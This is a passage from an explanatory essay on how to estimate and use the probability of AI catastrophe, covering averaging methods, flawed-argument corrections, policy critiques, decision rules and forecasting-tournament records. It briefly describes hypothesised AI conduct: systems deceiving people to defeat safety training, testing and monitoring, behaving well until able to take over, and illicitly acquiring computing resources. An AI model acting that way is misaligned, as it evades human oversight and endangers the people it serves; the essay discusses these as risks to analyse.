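The same is true of Bates's simulation, whose results had a mean of about 9.6%. The original 18.7% came from taking the geometric mean of odds at each stage and multiplying the results. Using the ordinary mean at each stage gives 9.7%, which differs from the simulation's mean only because of random variation and some missing answers. So the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes entirely from switching averages, first within the stages and then across the final results. Critics rightly objected that anyone making a single bet on catastrophe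 should use the mean, which is 9.6% for someone who accepts the simulated distribution.

Even 9.6% may understate what the respondents believed. The simulation mixes different people's answers as if the stages were independent, but people who were pessimistic about one stage were often pessimistic about others. Multiplying each person's six answers and averaging the products gives about 17.3%. The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers at each stage, that figure rose to about 7%.

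Treating the simulated results as possible worlds is also a problem. One respondent might give alignment a 50% chance because they think luck will decide the outcome, and another because they think the problem is either easy or hopeless and nobody knows which. The survey records the same answer for both. Its results measure disagreement between people, not the chance that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

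The essay won a third prize in a contest for work that might change the views of Open Philanthropy. Schukraft cautions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. The essay's practical advice holds even if the objections to its headline figure are right. Bates recommends spending much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, because the best response may be very different in each case.

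The three theories about AI show how valuable this could be. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of takeover but has drawbacks as bad as adding 5 percentage points of risk. Someone who must decide now should adopt it, because halving the average risk of 13.7% removes 6.85 points, a net gain of 1.85. Someone who used the median would see a benefit of only half a point and wrongly reject it. If research first revealed which theory was right, the decision-maker would adopt the safeguard only if the risk was 40%, gaining 15 points a third of the time, or 5 points on average. The research would therefore add 3.15 points, more than the 1.85 gained from the safeguard without it.

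### The chance that a calculation is wrong

A single, precise estimate can also hide a wide range, because the argument behind it may be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a scientific report calculates the probability of a disaster, it really gives the probability assuming that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

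P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we still think disaster is unlikely, with a chance of one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is then one in a million. This brings the total risk to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report's argument is flawed.

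The chance that the report's argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

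Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

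The safety case did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. But nobody could be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years. Their new estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but the experts had missed a flaw in an argument on which everyone's life might have depended.

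Some physicists have given far more extreme figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A calculation might well produce such a number, but it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure the calculation was right.

If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, allowing for a flaw in it can raise the estimate far more than it can lower it, because a probability can't go below zero. For very high estimates, the reverse is true. Suppose someone's argument makes doom 99.9% likely, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case they would put doom at 20%. Their overall probability should be about 92%.

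The correction is usually small for moderate estimates, so it barely changes Carlsmith's 5%. It greatly changes the lowest estimate from his reviewers, 0.00002%. If we allow a 10% chance that the reasoning behind that figure is wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the total becomes about 0.1%, or five thousand times the original. The corrected estimate is no longer extreme, but it is still only a fiftieth of Carlsmith's.

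Ord and colleagues accept that their argument might also be flawed. If there is a 90% chance that we should accept the estimate of one in a billion and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the average is still about one in ten million.

### The humble cosmologist

The weak point of this method is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it for the Large Hadron Collider. People who are unsure often choose a small round number such as 1%, which can be a very strong claim about a speculative danger even though it sounds modest.

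In one thought experiment, a journalist asks a humble cosmologist for the probability that our world is a computer simulation whose makers will shut it down. The cosmologist says that nobody knows. When the journalist insists on numbers, the cosmologist says the risk could be anywhere from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, and gives a 1% chance to each of the hundred factors of ten. The next day's headline reports that a renowned cosmologist puts the chance of shutdown at 1 in 230, which is the average risk under those probabilities.

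The journalist has calculated correctly. In the top band, where the risk is between 10% and 100%, the average risk is about 39% if we spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. A 1% chance of being in that band therefore adds 0.39% to the overall average, and the other 99 bands together add only 0.04%. The median risk is 10⁻⁵⁰, but using it would ignore the only cases in which shutdown is a serious danger.

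Suppose someone offers the cosmologist a machine that is certain to prevent a shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. If the cosmologist goes by the overall estimate, they should switch it on. Most people would think this mad, since there is no direct evidence that the simulators exist.

The mistake is in the distribution, which expresses much less ignorance than it appears to. Giving the top band a 1% chance means taking seriously the idea that shutdown is a major threat, and the cosmologist has offered no reason for that. The decision also depends on the lower limit, which is arbitrary. If the cosmologist had gone down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and spread the probability evenly over a thousand bands, the mean would be about 1 in 2,300, and the machine would seem more dangerous than the simulators. Some people conclude that a single probability cannot express this kind of ignorance.

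The example of the three theories about AI has the same structure, since the theory with the 40% estimate accounts for 97% of the mean. Whether 13.7% is a reasonable probability of takeover depends almost entirely on whether it is reasonable to give that theory a one in three chance of being right. Someone who gave it that weight only because the list has three theories would repeat the cosmologist's mistake.

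### What could justify a very low number

A tiny probability is sometimes the modest estimate. The chance that 20 tosses of a fair coin will produce one particular sequence is about one in a million. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of an expert who instead assigns that sequence a 10% chance, and so claims to know something remarkable about the coin. Similarly, a detailed story about the future can deserve a very low prior because a huge number of other stories have equally good support.

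Averaging estimates without checking the reasons behind them can go badly wrong. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the mean is about 1%, which makes lottery tickets look like a good buy. But suppose the ten are estimating their chance of catching a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine might say one in 100 million because the sequence is long, while the tenth says one in ten after looking it up and finding it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The estimates are the same as in the lottery example, but here the tenth person's should be trusted over the others.

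We can calculate the odds of winning a lottery because we know how the draw works and can count the tickets. When a danger has no known mechanism, we can sometimes use symmetry instead. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. We can't rule this out, but not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the possibility gives us no reason to choose either. This argument doesn't work when a plausible mechanism makes one choice more dangerous than the other.

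In those cases, several independent arguments can justify a much lower probability of disaster than one argument can. If two arguments for safety each have an independent one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of disaster is one in a thousand when both are flawed, the probability of disaster by this route is one in a billion.

The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis used this approach for black holes. Several physical theories imply that any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, which present physics suggests they couldn't. Even if they could, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or grow so fast that similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed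 the dense stars we still see.

Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, checking a model's predictions against smaller and more common accidents, and asking a separate team to argue that the danger is real. Someone who wanted to show that the risk of AI takeover was one in a million could use all of these methods. They would also need safeguards that don't all fail for the same reason. An AI system good enough at deceiving people could defeat safety training, testing before release and human monitoring, so these three layers of protection may not be independent.

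## Whether one number can describe an unprecedented risk

The humble cosmologist's 1 in 230 was a correct average of probabilities that had no evidence behind them. Some critics think no published probability of AI extinction has evidence behind it either. Some of them want governments to ignore such figures, while others want experts to report how much they don't know alongside any number.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

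Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments using extinction forecasts to restrict what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or to guide private decisions. They argue that a state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that relies on a probability must be able to explain to the public where it came from. They think no available explanation is good enough.

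The most familiar basis for a probability is past frequency. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers, the reference class, have had accidents. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

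Calling the number a personal degree of belief doesn't avoid this problem. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that anyone who gives a one-off event a probability must first decide what kind of event it is. AI extinction could be described as a case of new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or a change in the nature of intelligence, and each description leads to a different number.

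A good causal model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones from them. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasts assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is far less certain than anything in the asteroid model and has no bearing on whether people would lose control. Listing the ways a catastrophe could happen doesn't replace such a theory. Sienicki and Sienicki score various pathways to disaster but warn that nobody has a calibrated way to turn the scores into a probability.

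That leaves the judgment of individual forecasters, whose guesses differ by orders of magnitude. Their track records may not tell us whom to trust, because someone excellent at predicting elections may have no skill at predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that track records barely reflect mistakes about rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, and so overestimates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that each forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which is the average squared error, it would take about a trillion.

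These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect them almost equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. That test would be difficult but possible, so exaggeration of small risks is easier to detect than the thought experiment suggests. But nobody can run the test on a thousand possible extinctions, and a forecaster who passed it on floods and coups might still be very bad at judging the risk of AI takeover.

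They also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts upwards, because a forecaster whose estimates cover a wide range gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, which may be far above the median. But the mean is the right figure for a bet, as it was for the person with three theories about AI, so reporting it doesn't distort the forecast.

They advise governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a sensible policy should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. This objection seems right. The essay's rule that people who want restrictions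 must justify their numbers is a view about legitimate government, not evidence about how large the danger is.

### When the evidence fits both theories

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that even a perfect Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power could not find a probability of doom that others would have to accept.

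The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value on the available evidence. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical. Astronomers may begin with different guesses, but each new observation of the asteroid's position is much more probable on some orbits than on others, so their estimates converge long before any collision.

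AI may not provide evidence of this kind. On one theory, AI systems behave well until they are strong enough to take over. On another, they behave well because companies and governments keep them under control. If both theories predict the same history up to today, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

Suppose the chance of doom is 90% if the dangerous theories are right and 1% if the safe ones are. A pessimist gives the dangerous theories an 80% chance and an optimist gives them 10%, so their overall probabilities of doom are 72% and 10%. If each year's evidence were twice as probable under the safe theories, ten years of evidence would divide the odds of the dangerous theories by 1,024, leaving the pessimist's probability of doom at 1.3% and the optimist's at 1.0%. But if each year's evidence is equally probable under both, the two will still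 be at 72% and 10% a century from now.

The essay traces the priors to the concepts people use, which it compares to programming languages. Under one well-known rule, a theory's prior halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. If deceptive AI takes ten more bits to describe in one language than in another, its prior is about a thousand times lower in the first. The length of the program needed to translate between the languages limits how far apart the priors can be, so the choice of language can't justify just any prior, although the limit may be very wide.

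The author illustrates the idea with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will eventually die. Yudkowsky compares it to an incoming asteroid. The example is not ideal, because Bostrom works out what to do for probabilities of doom from 1% to 99% without committing to one. As the author admits in a note, the two men disagree mainly about how to make the decision.

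The essay also makes an argument about the definition of doom. An existential catastrophe involves a permanent loss, but survivors might always recover later, so nobody can prove from a finite stretch of history that a loss is permanent. Any procedure that classifies simulated futures after a finite time will therefore get some wrong. This is true, but forecasters can avoid the problem by asking about an event with a deadline, such as human extinction by 2100.

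One commenter imagined a planet that had never been hit by anything, whose inhabitants see a Moon-sized object heading towards them. They could use physics to predict what would happen. The commenter argued that we similarly know a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics. People who disagree about doom constantly test each other's models against such facts, and an ideal reasoner who used all of them would reach an answer that hardly depended on the prior. The author replied that the inhabitants agree about how collisions work and only need to measure the object's path, whereas people disagree about the mechanism of AI doom itself. More evidence doesn't help decide between two theories if each piece of it is equally probable under both.

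The reply is right about what evidence has to do, but it doesn't show that the likelihood ratios are close to 1. Real theories often make different predictions in advance, even though it is easy to invent two that predict the same past by building the past into both. Soares expects AI to become dangerous suddenly, while Carlsmith expects early versions to work badly and improve, so a series of limited but alarming incidents is more probable on Carlsmith's view. The essay also goes too far in suggesting that people's priors could survive a thousand years of safe AI. A theory that superintelligence kills everyone within a decade of its arrival would be hard to defend after a thousand years of living alongside it. But so far we only have evidence from the years before superintelligence, which is much less informative.

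Robins's two estimates suggest that both sides are partly right. New evidence changed his mind about several of the eleven claims, but the changes partly cancelled out. His overall estimate moved only as much as it would have if everything he had learned had a combined likelihood ratio of 1.2.

The author's remedy is for people with rival views to agree in advance on warning signs and on which way each sign would move their estimates. Suppose the pessimist and the optimist agree that an AI system has an 80% chance of illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources by itself within five years if the theories that AI is dangerous are right, and a 10% chance if the theories that it is safe are right. If this happens, the pessimist's probability of doom becomes 87% and the optimist's becomes 43%. If it doesn't, they become 43% and 3%. The gap between them shrinks from 62 percentage points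 to 44 in the first case and 40 in the second. Without the agreement, each might treat the same event as support for their own view.

### Reporting ignorance separately

Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests a different remedy in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Experts would state how much evidence they have for a catastrophe, how much they have against it, and how much they don't know.

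He explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the other three. How confident should you be that the next roll will show a star?

- The strength of the evidence for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6, because only one face definitely has one.
- The share of the evidence that doesn't rule out a star, which he calls Plausibility, is 4/6, because only two faces are definitely blank.
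- A reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents the three unseen faces. If you could see all six, the three answers would be the same.

Belief in a claim and Belief in its opposite don't have to add up to 1. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. The accusation supports 80% Belief in the man's guilt but not 20% Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right.

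Lohn applies this to a group of forecasters who put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25%. He calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it, leaving out ignorance. Two experts with very different views could then both arrive at 25%:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
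|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who knows a lot | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows very little | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

A policymaker who heard only "25%" couldn't tell these experts apart. One thinks all the evidence has been gathered and the outcome depends on chance, so further research would help little. The other has almost no evidence, and research might change the answer completely. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong it is that it won't.

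The extra questions could also show what people disagree about. A group of sceptics in the same study put the probability at 0.1%, 250 times lower than the worried group did. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics had 49.95% evidence against it and the worried group had only 0.15%. Discussing the reasons for expecting safety would then be more useful to the two groups than discussing the reasons for expecting doom.

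However, the second expert's 25% depends on the assumption that the missing evidence would divide between catastrophe and safety in the same 1:3 ratio as the tiny amount already available. If we instead split the ignorance equally, the probability is 49.9%. The same change raises the probability of a star from 33% to 42%. Anyone who converts the three figures back into one probability has to decide how to divide the ignorance, and the original evidence doesn't settle that.

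Combining experts' estimates raises more difficulties. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's judgment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both, while Yager's rule, which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, gives 3% Belief and 32% Plausibility. Lohn concedes that the methods sometimes give strange results, and that asking experts for these figures is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable. He thinks the main benefit is clearer communication.

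His proposal also lacks a rule for making decisions. Suppose a ticket pays $6 if the die shows a star. It is worth $1 if we go by Belief, $2 by probability and $4 by Plausibility. One standard approach to imprecise probabilities, which replace a single number with a range, is to buy the ticket for less than $1 and sell it for more than $4, but it has no rule for prices in between. For the expert who knows very little about AI, the range runs from a Belief of 0.1% to a Plausibility of 99.7%. A government that acted only on Belief would ignore almost every danger that had never happened, while acting only on Plausibility would mean treating every danger that nobody can rule out, including the cosmologist's simulators, as nearly certain.

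### Choosing with a range

Economists have studied how to make decisions with ranges. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, begins with the problem of missing data. Suppose 80% of the people surveyed respond, and 30% of those have a certain disease. The share of everyone surveyed who have it could be anywhere from 24% to 44%, depending on how many of the people who didn't respond have it. Surveying more people in the same way wouldn't narrow the range. To get a single number, researchers often assume that the missing people are like the others. The die's probability of 1/3 came from the same kind of assumption. Manski thinks researchers should report the range unless they have good reason to believe the assumption.

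He recommends choosing an action by a rule called minimax regret. For each option, we find the most we could lose by choosing it instead of whatever would have turned out best. We then pick the option with the smallest maximum loss.

Suppose the risk of takeover could be anything from 0.1% to 40%, and we are again considering the safeguard that halves it but has drawbacks as bad as 5 percentage points of risk. If we adopt the safeguard, the most we can lose is 4.95 points, when the risk is only 0.1%. If we reject it, we could lose 15 points, when the risk is 40%. Under minimax regret, we should therefore adopt it. But if the range went only up to 15%, we could lose at most 2.5 points by rejecting the safeguard, less than the 4.95 we could lose by adopting it, so under the same rule we should reject it. Under a more cautious rule, which compares only the worst final outcomes, we would still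 adopt it, because the worst outcome would be equivalent to a 12.5% risk with the safeguard and 15% without it. The decision depends on which rule we use and on the top of the range, which may be as hard to justify as a single probability.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, doubts that anyone can justify even a range. He discusses a model in which four things could save humanity: AI stops improving, people ban dangerous AI, AI's goals turn out to be safe, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%. But there may also be safeguards that nobody has thought of, and we have no idea how many. Adding one, also with a 50% chance of failing, reduces the chance of doom to about 3.1%, and adding four reduces it to 0.39%.

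Grossi's calculation considers only unknown ways to survive. There may also be unknown ways to die, which would raise the probability. His example therefore gives no reason to think the risk is low, but it does strengthen his case against ranges. *Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies the same obstacle in current risk analysis, where analysts can't yet list the catastrophes that would need probabilities.

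### Decisions that cannot wait

Many Bayesians would reply that we have to act anyway, and that refusing to state a probability only hides the one we are using. A government that cares about expected value and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the risk were below 10%, because halving a 10% risk is worth exactly 5 points. If it states its estimate, other people can ask for the reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number when they discuss Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which implies a cutoff of roughly 0.015%.

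The philosopher Huw Price defends using rough probabilities when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues for a rule of risk management under which the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks the journal *Nature* broke this rule in 2023, when an editorial urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday and focus on present harms.

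Price compares the situation to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the shuttle's booster seals, had warned six months earlier that the seals could fail and kill the crew. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers first agreed to recommend a delay but gave way under pressure from NASA. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had said they were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100.

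Nobody had run trials large enough to settle which figure was right. But NASA didn't need to know that to see that waiting for warmer weather was better than risking seven lives. The engineers also had evidence about how cold affected the seals, which mattered more for that launch than either overall figure.

The comparison supports using rough estimates, but it doesn't show that AI developers should stop. The engineers had designed the part they were worried about, as Price acknowledges, and they were asking for a short delay. Restrictions on AI could last for years and deprive people of large benefits. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for AI that threatens the species. Scientific arguments turn out to be flawed so often that probably no one could show that a powerful new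 technology meets this standard. Failing to meet it may be a good reason to investigate a danger, but requiring developers to meet it before going ahead could rule out almost everything.

Price and his opponents also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Price puts it on people who would dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it could do so much harm, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who would restrict AI. Each position protects against one kind of mistake. An expected value calculation includes both kinds, but it requires at least a rough probability.

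How precise the probability needs to be depends on the decision. If the safeguard's drawbacks were only as bad as a 0.01 percentage point increase in risk, it would be worth adopting whenever the risk was above 0.02%. Someone who thought the risk could be anything from 0.1% to 40% could adopt it without narrowing that range.

People may also be able to compare precautions without agreeing on the total risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model dangers from AI. Nobody can test such models against the catastrophes they are meant to prevent, so the participants favoured building several models with different assumptions. Two models might disagree widely about how much damage to expect but agree that one precaution would help more than another. For some decisions, that agreement may be more useful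 than an accurate estimate of the total risk.

Cosmos Institute points out that governments already prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. Institutions can fund several approaches, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and demand results before spending more. These are sensible first steps, but they help less with a decision such as whether to halt AI development for a decade. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 40% may reasonably want opposite things, so a government making that choice has to decide whose estimates deserve more weight.

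## What forecasters estimate and how well they have done

There are obvious reasons to give extra weight to AI researchers, who know the technology, and superforecasters, who have a record of predicting world events. They disagree widely about AI catastrophe, but people in both groups have also made near-term forecasts, some of which can now be checked against what happened.

### Surveys of AI researchers

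In a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the probability of human extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures.

The answer also depends on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which the audience at a Harvard University event answered nearly the same question. Their median answer before the event was around 50%. People who chose to attend were probably more worried than most. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced in the two years since the researchers answered.

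Language models' estimates fall between those of the two groups. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question. The models learned from human writing, so their answers are better evidence of what people have written about AI risk than of the risk itself.

Researchers can want caution without giving a high estimate of the risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

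### The 2022 tournament

People who answer a survey rarely have to defend their numbers. An ordinary forecasting tournament is more demanding because it rewards accurate predictions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that such tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that reveal much about the distant future.

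The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was an attempt to get around this. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and biological threats. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century. The organisers offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

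The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk was 0.38%. Seven participants put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Among the others, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

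The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. The experts who stayed may have taken existential risk unusually seriously.

The format in which people state small probabilities may matter even more. When the organisers asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, because the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could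 change an estimate by a factor of ten or a hundred.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants discussed their forecasts for four months and were offered money for persuading each other, but neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence carefully. They argue it makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

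Two other findings fit this explanation. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were about AI in the long run.

The first finding may not reflect an error. Someone who agrees with Soares that AI becomes dangerous suddenly should expect several ordinary years followed by a disaster, which would produce the same pattern. The second is harder to explain away because it is a mistake about what other participants in the tournament believed.

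The failure to converge is weaker evidence that the participants reasoned poorly than it may seem. Many experts had probably heard the main arguments before, and arguments they had already taken into account should not change their estimates again. A large update can also look small in percentage points. If a superforecaster at 0.38% heard evidence five times more probable if AI will cause extinction than if it won't, the estimate should rise to only 1.9%. Even so, learning that dozens of thoughtful people disagree with you is evidence, and most participants seem to have given it little weight.

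Some participants blamed the format. One, on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous users, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the reasoning behind the forecast was no longer fresh. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

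| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

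The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from rapid improvement in language models. If we treat them as one piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change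 slowly.

People who made accurate short-range forecasts were about as worried about the long-term risks as people who made poor ones. Short-range accuracy therefore gives little reason to favor either the experts' estimate of 6% or the superforecasters' 1%.

The resolved questions covered test scores, energy, weapons and similar matters, so they could hardly have shown which forecasters were right about whether AI systems would seek power or whether people could stop them. Humanity's survival since 2022 is also almost no evidence for one forecast over another. If the danger were constant from year to year, someone who put extinction by 2100 at 6% would have given humanity a 99.76% chance of surviving the first three years, and someone who put it at 1% would have given it a 99.96% chance. The likelihood ratio between them is almost exactly 1.

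The superforecasters were wrong about AI progress, but they were never especially optimistic about that part of the argument. Those who reviewed Carlsmith's premises thought dangerous systems were more likely than he did, but estimated a lower overall risk because they expected people to contain the damage. If AI arrives sooner than they expected, people will have less time to prepare, which is a reason to raise the estimate, but the test scores don't show that containment will fail.

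### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

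Todd's forecasts were higher than most, but several were still too low. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In early 2025, nobody could be sure whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

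The largest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were closer. They gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040.

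Some forecasts were accurate. The Epoch AI post *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions for five tests with the results at the end of 2025. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right for a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity test. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

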